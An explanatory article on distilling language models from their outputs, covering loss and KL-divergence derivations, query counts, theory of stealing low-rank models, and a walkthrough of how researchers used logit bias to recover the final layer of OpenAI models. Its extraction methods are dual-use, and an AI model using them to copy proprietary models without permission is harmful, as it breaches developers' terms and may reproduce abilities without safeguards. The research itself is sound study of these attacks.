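# Distilling a large language model from its outputs, and the limits of copying a model through its answers

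## What it means to train one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the responses and trains the student to produce similar ones. Engineers first used the technique to shrink their own models, so that a small network could do most of what a larger one did and be less expensive to run. It also works between companies, because anyone who can buy answers from a commercial model is technically able to train on them. How much of the teacher ends up in the student depends on what the teacher's interface returns and on what counts as a copy.

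### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given all the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Suppose a very small model tutors children in arithmetic, the text so far is "17 × 6 =", and only three tokens can follow: 102, the right answer; 62, which a child gets by forgetting to carry the 4; and 23, the result of adding instead of multiplying.

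For each candidate the network computes a score, its logit. Say the logits are 2 for 62, 1.5 for 102 and 0 for 23. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The tutor's probabilities are therefore 57% for 62, 35% for 102 and 8% for 23. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. At $T = 2$ they become 47%, 36% and 17%. Lowering it towards zero shifts nearly all the probability to 62.

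To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is sampling, and it is why the same prompt can bring back different answers on different occasions. The alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. Either way, the probability of a whole response $t$ to a prompt $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

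$$p(t \mid s) = \prod_j p(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})$$

If the tutor gives 35% to "102" and then 90% to a full stop, the complete answer "102." has a probability of 31.5%.

The logits depend on the network's parameters, or weights, which number in the billions in a large model. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by running the network over an enormous body of text and adjusting them little by little to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically as an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. When another model wrote those answers, the fine-tuning is distillation. Such a student has usually been pretrained already, so it had some of its abilities before it was trained on the teacher's answers.

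### From soft targets to whole sentences

Bucila and colleagues introduced the idea of training one model on another's answers in 2006, as a way to compress a large model. They used the large model to generate synthetic data and trained a small classifier on it, according to *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought the approach had been held back because people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever parameters implement it.

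The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative too. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects how the network generalises. An ordinary training label, or hard target, contains only the word "BMW". Hinton and colleagues trained the student on all the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, and raised the temperature in both networks so that the very small probabilities would have some effect on the training.

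Their test on handwritten digits shows how much information those lists contain. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also had to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about them only from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave for images of other digits. In speech recognition, a network trained with hard targets on 3% of the data correctly labelled 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of sound). With soft targets it reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on all the data.

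These results need the teacher's probabilities, and a person chatting with a model sees only words. The step that made text sufficient came from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of teaching a small translation model. In the word-level version the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position in a sentence. The sequence-level version would ideally match the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations, but their number grows exponentially with length and nobody can sum over them. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single translation that the teacher rates highly. The procedure then has three steps:

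1. Train the teacher.
2. Have it translate every sentence in the training set, using beam search (a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences alive at once).
3. Train the student on those translations as if a person had written them.

The last step is ordinary training on text, and the student's developer needs no probabilities for it.

The approximation worked even though the chosen translation typically held only a percent or two of the teacher's total probability. On English to German, an 84-million-parameter student trained without a teacher and using greedy decoding scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Word-level distillation raised the score to 15.4, and sequence-level distillation raised it to 18.9. The 221-million-parameter teacher scored 19.5 with beam search, but the student ran about ten times as fast, at 1,051 words a second against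 102 on the same graphics card.

Ten years later, training on the teacher's generated text is still the dominant approach when only the teacher's text is available, according to *SODA* (2026), which proposes a rival method.

### What the student's developer can see

Teachers differ in how much of themselves they expose. From most to least, the student's developer may have:

1. **The weights.** The developer can run the teacher at will and read every internal value.
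2. **Full logits.** For "17 × 6 =", the developer sees 2, 1.5 and 0, and the same for every other token on the list, at every position.
3. **A few top probabilities.** The developer sees 57% for 62 and 35% for 102, and nothing about the rest.
4. **The full text with its reasoning.** Many current models write out their working before the final answer. From this reasoning trace the developer would see the multiplication of 7 by 6 and the point at which the 4 went missing.
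5. **The final text only.** The developer sees "62".

An interface can mix these, for example by returning top probabilities while hiding the reasoning. Researchers usually divide the list in two. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a method "white-box" if it uses the teacher's internal representations or token probabilities, and "black-box" if it uses only the teacher's text, which is typically bought through an API, the connection other companies' software uses to send prompts to a model.

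Users of open-weight models can get everything on the list. Customers of the leading closed services get much less in 2026, and for the strongest models they get only what is near the bottom of the list. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* still includes an option to return the log probabilities of output tokens. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that option and the temperature setting unless they switch reasoning off. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests to switch reasoning off, and the raw reasoning is never visible through the API, though customers can ask for a summary.

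Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on newer models. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Customers still receive the raw reasoning in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back on the next turn of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the reasoning is encrypted to prevent distillation.

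The objection is to distillation without permission. Developers routinely distill their own flagship models, with full access to them, into smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) counts this as authorised distillation, along with training on an open model whose license permits it. It contrasts both with "adversarial" distillation, in which outsiders covertly collect a model's outputs, often in breach of its terms of use. The term "adversarial" is the Forum's, and the Forum is an association of the companies that own the most sought-after teacher models. The training can be identical in both cases. The differences are consent and, the Forum argues, safety, because an outsider may reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service prohibit unauthorised distillation, but large campaigns of it have still been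 alleged.

### Four things "a copy" can mean

A headline that one company has "copied" another's model could describe very different achievements. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them for classifiers, and its scheme also works for language models with one adjustment, because they sample their answers at random. Suppose the arithmetic tutor takes a test of 100 questions, always giving its most probable answer. It gets 90 right, and "17 × 6" is among the ten it gets wrong.

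**Equal scores on tasks.** A student that also gets 90 right matches the teacher in this sense, even if it correctly answers 102 to "17 × 6" and its ten mistakes are on entirely different questions from the teacher's. The two models then give the same answer to only 80 of the 100 questions. Jagielski and colleagues rank this as the easiest goal because the student doesn't need to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and it may even score higher than the teacher. Benchmark results measure only this kind of match.

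**Fidelity** usually means how often the student gives the same output as the teacher to the same prompts, right or wrong. If the teacher forgets to carry and answers 62, a faithful student must also answer 62. If the teacher gets 90 of 100 multiplications right, a student that carries properly and gets all 100 right has a fidelity of only 90%, because correcting the teacher's errors lowers fidelity. Fidelity also depends on the set of prompts. Perfect agreement on a hundred multiplications doesn't show whether the two models would agree on fractions or respond the same way to a child who is upset about homework.

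A student copies the teacher's **distribution of behaviour** if it gives every possible reply to every prompt with the same probability as the teacher, including the wording of explanations and the rare odd reply. When sampled a hundred times on "17 × 6", the teacher answers 62 about 57 times, 102 about 35 times and 23 about 8 times. A student that answers 62 every time passes a fidelity test run with greedy decoding, because its most probable answer is the same, but it does not match the teacher's probabilities. For classifiers, the nearest equivalent in Jagielski and colleagues' scheme is functional equivalence, which means identical output on every possible input. They call it the hardest goal that anyone can pursue from inputs and outputs alone.

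A student can nearly match its teacher's scores without matching the teacher's distribution over answers. In 2016, Kim and Rush's most successful purely sequence-level translation student nearly caught up with its teacher's scores, but its output was much less varied. On average, it put 16.9% of its probability on the one translation that greedy decoding produced, while its teacher put 1.3%.

Randomness also makes fidelity harder to measure. If a student had the same probabilities as the tutor for "17 × 6", and each model answered once, the two answers would agree only 46% of the time ($0.574^2 + 0.348^2 + 0.078^2 \approx 0.457$, with the probabilities taken to one more digit). Disagreement between single samples is therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

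Answers alone cannot establish that a student has the same parameters as its teacher, the way a copied file has the same contents as the original. A student could be indistinguishable from its teacher in every conversation and still have none of its weights. Suppose one unit inside the teacher multiplies its input by 3 and passes the result on if it is positive, and the next layer multiplies that by 2. An input of 4 comes out as 24. If the 3 becomes a 6 and the 2 becomes a 1, every input still gives the same result as before. One can also reorder the units within a layer, or add a unit that never contributes anything, and no prompt will reveal the change. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that for many kinds of network, exact recovery from input-output behaviour is impossible in principle, because querying can at most identify the family of networks that behave alike.

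## Why repeated querying can reproduce a model's behaviour

A model's reply to a prompt is a random draw from a probability distribution, so anyone who collects enough replies can estimate that distribution. Training a student model on the replies does this automatically, because the usual training loss is lowest when the student gives every reply the same probability as the teacher. The student's developer never sees the teacher's probabilities. This result assumes unlimited data and a student flexible enough to represent the teacher's distribution, and it covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer sent.

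### The loss, and what minimises it

Write $p(r \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives response $r$ to prompt $x$, and $q(r \mid x)$ for the student's probability. The developer has $n$ prompts, each with a response from the teacher. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the student's probability for those responses:

$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(r_i \mid x_i)$$

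With natural logarithms, a response adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 50%, 2.3 if 10%, and 4.6 if 1%. Training lowers the average of these values.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) write the loss in this form in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Each term uses the probability that the student assigns to one token of the teacher's response, given the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens.

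As the responses to one prompt accumulate, their average loss approaches an average weighted by the teacher's true probabilities, which is known as the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting $\sum_r p(r) \log p(r)$ splits it in two:

$$-\sum_r p(r)\log q(r) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_r p(r)\log p(r)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_r p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

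The teacher's entropy measures how varied its replies are, and nothing the student does can change it. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is never negative, because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Putting $t = q(r)/p(r)$ gives

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_r p(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} \;\le\; \sum_r p(r)\left(\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0$$

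and the divergence is zero only if $q(r) = p(r)$ for every response. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering the KL divergence, and the lowest possible loss belongs to a student identical to the teacher on that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the link between training on a teacher's outputs and the "forward" KL divergence, the one that runs from teacher to student. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, derives the same identity for pretraining, where a large body of text takes the teacher's place. Statisticians call the procedure maximum likelihood.

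Suppose a teacher answers a certain prompt with A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Its entropy is 0.802. Four possible students would have these losses:

| Student's probabilities for A, B and C | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.802 | 0 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.887 | 0.085 |
| 33.3% each | 1.099 | 0.297 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.396 | 0.594 |

The student in the last row nearly always gives the teacher's most common answer, yet it has the highest loss, higher even than that of a student that guesses at random. Three in ten of the training examples are B or C, and its loss on each of those is 4.6.

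Kim and Rush trained the student on a single highly rated translation. A student trained only on the highest-rated response learns to give that response every time, while one trained on random samples also learns how often the teacher says something else.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that, for long responses, the KL divergence over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences between next-token probabilities at each position, averaged over beginnings that the teacher wrote. The paper also notes that summing the token losses preserves this equality, but averaging them over each response's length generally breaks it. Suppose the teacher gives a 10-token reply half the time and a 20-token reply the other half, and the two differ from the first token. If the software divides each reply's loss by its length, the first token of the short reply gets twice the weight of the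 first token of the long one, so the loss is lowest for a student that gives the short reply two-thirds of the time.

### How accurate an estimate from samples is

The developer has a finite number of responses, so the frequencies in the data differ from the teacher's probabilities by chance. If the teacher answers A with probability $p$ and the developer asks $n$ times, the standard error of the observed frequency is

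$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the answer with a probability of 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 samples and 0.46 points after 10,000, so a hundred times as many queries reduce the error tenfold. If the interface returned the full list of probabilities, one query would show 70%, 20% and 10% exactly. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying the model's behaviour on this prompt slower and more expensive, but not impossible. How many queries it would take to copy a whole model is a separate mathematical problem.

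The same arithmetic lets a large dataset reveal patterns too faint to see in a small one. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a preference for a particular animal, had them write only numbers, and trained students on those numbers. They compared each student with a control whose teacher had no such preference. With 1,000 examples, preference for the intended animal had increased more than preference for any alternative for only 2 of the 16 animals tested. With 40,000 examples, it had done so for 14. The signal in small datasets was often imprecise, so a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that leaned towards lions. More distinct examples strengthened the effect even when the number of training rows was fixed at 60,000, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

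The student estimates the distribution of the responses in its training set, which may differ from the one the teacher's network computes. If A, B and C are single tokens and the developer collects answers at a temperature of 0.5, the teacher gives A 91% of the time, B 7% and C 2%, and the student learns those probabilities. Many services also exclude improbable tokens before drawing one. A rule that keeps the smallest group of tokens holding at least 90% of the probability would remove C, and C would not appear in the responses however many queries the developer made. The developer can also change the distribution by filtering the responses. If A is the correct answer and the developer discards every wrong response, a student that always answers A has the lowest loss.

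### From a finite number of prompts to all of them

A table of collected answers would not help with a prompt that is not in it, and nobody can collect answers to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. The student can still respond to new prompts as the teacher would, because it is a network that uses the same weights for every prompt.

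The network condenses the text so far into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, before it scores the candidates for the next token. Each candidate token has its own vector, and its logit is the product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). Aboulalaâ explains that texts with similar continuations have similar vectors, so a change in the weights that raises a token's probability after one text also tends to raise it after the others. If the arithmetic tutor fails to carry in "17 × 6" and several hundred other multiplications, the student may learn to make the same mistake in "18 × 7", even though nobody asked the tutor that question.

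Pretraining does even more to reduce the number of answers the developer needs. The teacher's responses only have to change the student's existing behaviour to match the teacher's, which is a much smaller task than teaching it a language from nothing.

Results from Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, show how much difference the starting point makes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems by trial and error, a process called reinforcement learning. They then used it as a teacher for five students, keeping only its correct solutions. The scores are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

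| Student | Before training | One solution to each of 8,739 problems | All 57,380 correct solutions to those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 18.0 | 23.2 |

Training on fewer than nine thousand solutions raised Qwen3-4B's score by 34 points. This was the most favourable case, because the student and the teacher started from the same base model. Training on the same solutions raised the score of Gemma-2-2B, which could solve hardly any of the problems beforehand, by 14 points to 18%.

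### Why new prompts are worth more than repeats

The last two columns of the table are also relevant to a developer with a fixed budget, who must choose between asking many questions once each and asking fewer questions many times. For four of the five students, adding all the teacher's other correct solutions changed the score by no more than 1.3 points. Only Gemma-2-2B gained much from them. It also had the lowest starting score, and a weaker student may need to see more ways of solving the same problem.

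A single response to a prompt reveals almost nothing about the teacher's probabilities for that prompt, but the student's weights pool evidence from similar prompts. Suppose a tutor forgets to carry in 20% of multiplications. Asking it "17 × 6" ten thousand times would measure its error rate on that question only, while asking it ten thousand different multiplications once each would measure the overall rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points and also show whether it makes more errors with larger numbers. Repeats are most useful when the developer wants the exact spread of answers to a particular prompt, which a test that marks answers right or wrong, like MATH500, doesn't measure.

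*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter student on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They built seven datasets, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's average score on mathematics and programming tests from the logarithms of the number of distinct prompts and the number of responses to each. To compare the two, they measured both in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation raised the predicted score by 4.8 points for prompts and 2.6 for responses per prompt.

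The fit was close, but it is based on only seven datasets, and the four smallest all had one response per prompt, so the ratio between the two figures is rough. Collecting more responses per prompt also clearly helped. When Liu and colleagues nearly doubled the responses per prompt in the final step, using about the same prompts, the score on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 41.3 to 49.3. They advise adding new prompts while good ones are available, and collecting more responses per prompt once good prompts run out.

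Results from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher judges them, complicate this advice. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) reports that, for one pair of models, the student scored 44.74 on mathematics tests after training on a single prompt and 46.77 after training on 3,840 prompts with the same total number of attempts. But the choice of prompt mattered a great deal. In programming, students trained on one selected prompt started at 53.30 and finished between 50.03 and 61.37, so some became worse.

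These students generated a new attempt each time they saw the prompt, and a long attempt contains a separate prediction for every token, so one question can give the student very many different partial texts to continue. The loss depends on how well training covers the texts that the student may have to continue, which the number of prompts measures only roughly. A developer who buys final answers of a few words gets few such texts from each prompt, and so depends more on having many prompts.

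### Behaviours too rare to appear in the data

If a behaviour appears in one response in 100,000, the probability that it never appears in $n$ independent responses is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/100{,}000}$$

After 100,000 queries, there is about a 37% chance that the developer has missed it entirely. The chance falls to 5% after 300,000 queries and to below 1% after about 460,000.

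Collecting an example of a rare behaviour also doesn't ensure that the student learns it. If the teacher does something once in 100,000 responses, a set of 300,000 would contain three examples on average. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, the developer would need about a hundred examples, and so ten million responses. Training does little to correct the student's rate, because the loss counts each response equally. If the student does it once in ten million responses, the error adds less than 0.00004 to the KL divergence. The KL divergence was more than two thousand times as large for the student that answered A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

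Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same problem from the perspective of a developer testing its own model. A model may give only safe responses in a small trial but reveal dangerous information when it answers billions of requests. Their method estimates the probability that each query will produce a given behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested.

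A rate of one in 100,000 may be an average over very different prompts. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a tenth of responses to one prompt in ten thousand, and never otherwise. A developer who knows that prompt has a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour within 30 queries, while one who doesn't would need hundreds of thousands of queries for the same chance. The number of queries in a copying campaign is therefore a poor guide to which rare behaviours it captured, unless the prompts are also known.

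### Prompts unlike those in the data

The loss is an average over only the prompts that the developer sent. Two students of the arithmetic tutor, both trained only on multiplications, could match the teacher's probabilities exactly on every multiplication and still behave differently on other prompts. If a child writes that the homework has made her cry, one student might comfort her as the teacher would, while the other replies with a times table. Their losses would be equal, and more multiplication data would not reveal the difference. Their replies to the child depend on their pretraining and on how their networks happen to generalise.

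Generalising from a sample of prompts often works, because a habit that the teacher shows on many kinds of prompt is likely to carry over to others. It fails when the teacher responds differently to certain prompts that the sample leaves out. If the teacher changes its behaviour only when a prompt contains a certain password, a developer who never sends the password has no evidence of the change.

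The gap can also appear partway through a reply. The student is trained to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. *SODA* points out that an early mistake leaves the student continuing text that its training examples didn't cover, and further errors can then build up.

### Students too small to match the teacher

A student with too few parameters may be unable to match the teacher's probabilities on every prompt, however much data it has. It then learns the distribution closest to the teacher's that it can represent, as measured by KL divergence. Which distribution is closest depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured.

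Suppose a student is so limited that it computes the same internal vector for two prompts and must give both the same answer probabilities. The teacher always answers the first with A and the second with B, and the developer sends the two equally often. The student's average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when it gives each answer a probability of 50%, so it answers B half the time to a prompt that the teacher always answers with A. If it gave A a probability of 99%, it would be almost perfect on the first prompt, but its average loss would be 2.31 because the loss on each B would be 4.6. If the developer sent the first prompt nine times as often as the second, the loss would be lowest at 90% A and 10% B for both, and the student would usually be wrong on the second prompt.

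The imbalance comes from the logarithm. The loss grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher produces approaches zero. When the student gives some probability to something the teacher would never produce, the loss rises only because a little less probability remains for the right answers. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes this as a drawback of the standard method, because it makes students spread their probability widely over the vocabulary. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates it with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. The student stretches its peak over both of the teacher's peaks and the gap between them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also notes that the distributions of students with limited capacity can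 become too diffuse.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, worked out the size of the effect. When training has converged, they proved, the student's entropy, averaged over the training data, is

$$H(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

In other words, any remaining distance between student and teacher appears as extra randomness in the student. Multiplying all the student's logits by a common factor is equivalent to changing its temperature. At the minimum, a tiny change in this factor cannot reduce the loss. This is possible only if the average logit is the same for tokens drawn from the teacher as for tokens drawn from the student, so the student's cross-entropy equals its own entropy. The student with two indistinguishable prompts fits the formula exactly, because its teacher has an entropy of zero and both the KL divergence and the student's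 entropy are 0.693.

Zucchet and Linderman checked the result in a miniature language model with 64 tokens. When the model had few contexts to learn, its entropy almost equalled the teacher's. When it had more to learn than its weights could hold, its entropy rose above the teacher's. They then tested OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. Entropy and loss were nearly equal in models of several sizes, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning, and both were lower in the larger models. The equality failed when they tested the fine-tuned models on the pretraining text, as expected, because the result holds only for the data a model was last trained on. They conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability to text that the data would not contain, and are not typically overconfident about the most likely words. The OLMo 2 data did not come from a single teacher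 model, but a student of ChatGPT or Claude would minimise the same loss.

A small leak of probability onto implausible tokens matters in a long reply. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3% of its probability on such tokens at each step. In a reply of 500 tokens, it would draw about 15 of them, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in a million. Each one becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. The student's developer can reduce the problem by sampling at a lower temperature or cutting off the least probable tokens, but this also removes some rare answers that the teacher would have given. Training objectives that work against the leak directly use the teacher's probabilities or feedback on what the student writes, which a fixed set of the teacher's replies doesn't provide.

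## What can be proved about recovering a model from its outputs

No algorithm can copy every possible language model with a feasible number of queries. Mathematicians have proved that an efficient copying method exists for models with a simple enough structure. If the interface reveals logits, a developer can calculate some of the model's weights, and researchers did this to commercial models in 2024. Even unlimited queries cannot determine all the weights, because different weights can produce identical answers.

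### Models that have little to remember

Suppose a program writes strings of twenty letters, each an *a* or a *b*. At any moment it is in one of two hidden states, calm or excited. Each state has its own letter probabilities, and the program may switch states after each letter. To predict the last ten letters from the first ten, an observer needs only the probability that the program is now calm. If the first ten letters, $h$, make that probability 30%, then the probability of any ending $f$ is

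$$\Pr(f \mid h) = 0.3\,\Pr(f \mid \text{calm}) + 0.7\,\Pr(f \mid \text{excited})$$

There are 1,024 possible beginnings and 1,024 possible endings, so a table with a column for each beginning and a row for each ending has more than a million entries. Yet every column is a mixture of the same two columns, so the table has rank 2. A table's rank is the smallest number of its columns needed to build all the others by scaling and adding.

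*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient algorithm can copy any model whose tables have low rank wherever one divides the text into a beginning and a continuation. For each query, the developer chooses a beginning and receives one random continuation, without any probabilities. The copy is accurate in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of texts. At a distance of 0.01, a feature that appears in 40% of the teacher's texts appears in 39% to 41% of the copy's.

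For each position in the text, the algorithm stores a few representative beginnings whose columns can be mixed to build the column for any other beginning. It also stores how the mixture changes when the text grows by one letter. To write, it draws each letter from the probabilities that the current mixture implies, then updates the mixture. The main difficulty is that each update multiplies the errors left by the previous ones, so the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by replacing the calculated mixture at every step with the permitted mixture that has the smallest KL divergence from it.

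The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the size of the alphabet, the text's length and the inverse of the permitted error. Doubling the length therefore multiplies each by at most a roughly constant factor, whereas if they grew exponentially, every extra letter would do so. Polynomial growth can still lead to impractically large numbers. For example, the fourth power of 1,000 is a trillion.

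### Why it helps to choose the prompts

Some low-rank models are hard to learn from samples of their output alone. For example, a model could write 100 random binary digits and then a final one that depends on a secret list of some of the 100 positions. The final digit should be 1 if the number of 1s at those positions is odd, and 0 otherwise, but the model writes the wrong digit 10% of the time. The rank is only 2, because all that matters at any point is whether the count so far is odd or even. But there are $2^{100}$ possible lists. Finding the right one from random examples is called the noisy parity problem, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it.

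A developer who can choose the first 100 digits solves it easily. With a 1 in the first position and 0s everywhere else, the final digit will usually be 1 if the first position is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Repeating the query 25 times and taking the majority answer makes a mistake very unlikely. Doing this for all 100 positions takes 2,500 queries and is almost certain to reveal the whole list.

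### Do real language models have low rank?

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar structure in real models, using logits instead of probabilities. They combined up to 10,000 beginnings with as many continuations and made a table of the model's next-token logits after each combination. In a range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the original.

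Whether this remains true for the table of all possible texts, which matters for copying but is far too large to compute, depends on how quickly the table's singular values fall. Each singular value measures how much one independent direction contributes to the table. If the $i$-th singular value falls faster than $1/i^{0.5}$, a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table grows. If it falls more slowly, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the exponent was about 0.54, just above the 0.5 threshold, and it barely changed as the table grew. For a smaller OLMo model before any training, it was about 0.37.

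In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can copy models whose logit tables are close to low rank. The algorithm needs more information than Liu and Moitra's, because each query must return the log-probability of every token. The theorem also requires the error of the best rank-$r$ approximation to fall as $1/r^C$ for some large constant $C$, but in an OLMo model with a billion parameters, it fell much more slowly, as roughly $1/r^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error would mean multiplying the rank by about 1,000.

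They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy, with a rank of 4,000, wrote about a baby bear who was "very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The text is recognisably English, but this result is far from copying a modern chatbot.

### What the logits reveal about the last layer

Logits also reveal something about the weights themselves. A token's logit is the product of the token's own vector and a hidden vector $h$, the $d$ numbers that summarise the text so far. With the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, the whole list of logits is

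$$z = W h$$

The matrix $W$ is the model's last layer and is the same for every prompt. The number of tokens in the vocabulary is often at least ten times the model's width, $d$.

Take a model with a width of 2 and four tokens, A, B, C and D, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of A, B, C and D |
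|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2, −5 |

The developer sees only the last column. The third list of logits is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two. Each list has four logits, but the lists vary in only two independent directions, so the developer learns that $d = 2$.

The first two lists, written side by side, also give the final matrix in an altered form:

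$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The developer knows the matrix on the left but not the two on the right. A model with the left-hand matrix as its last layer, and hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first two prompts, would produce the same logits. The developer has therefore recovered $W$ up to a linear change of coordinates, and cannot tell from the logits alone which coordinates the teacher uses.

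### How researchers recovered the last layer of commercial models

Two groups published this method in March 2024. At the time, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues combined these features in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They added a large bias to four tokens so that these appeared in the top five along with the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bias gave the four tokens' logits relative to that token's logit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 such queries give a complete list of logits for one prompt. The number of lists the method needs is slightly larger than the model's width.

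With OpenAI's permission, they tried it on five models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

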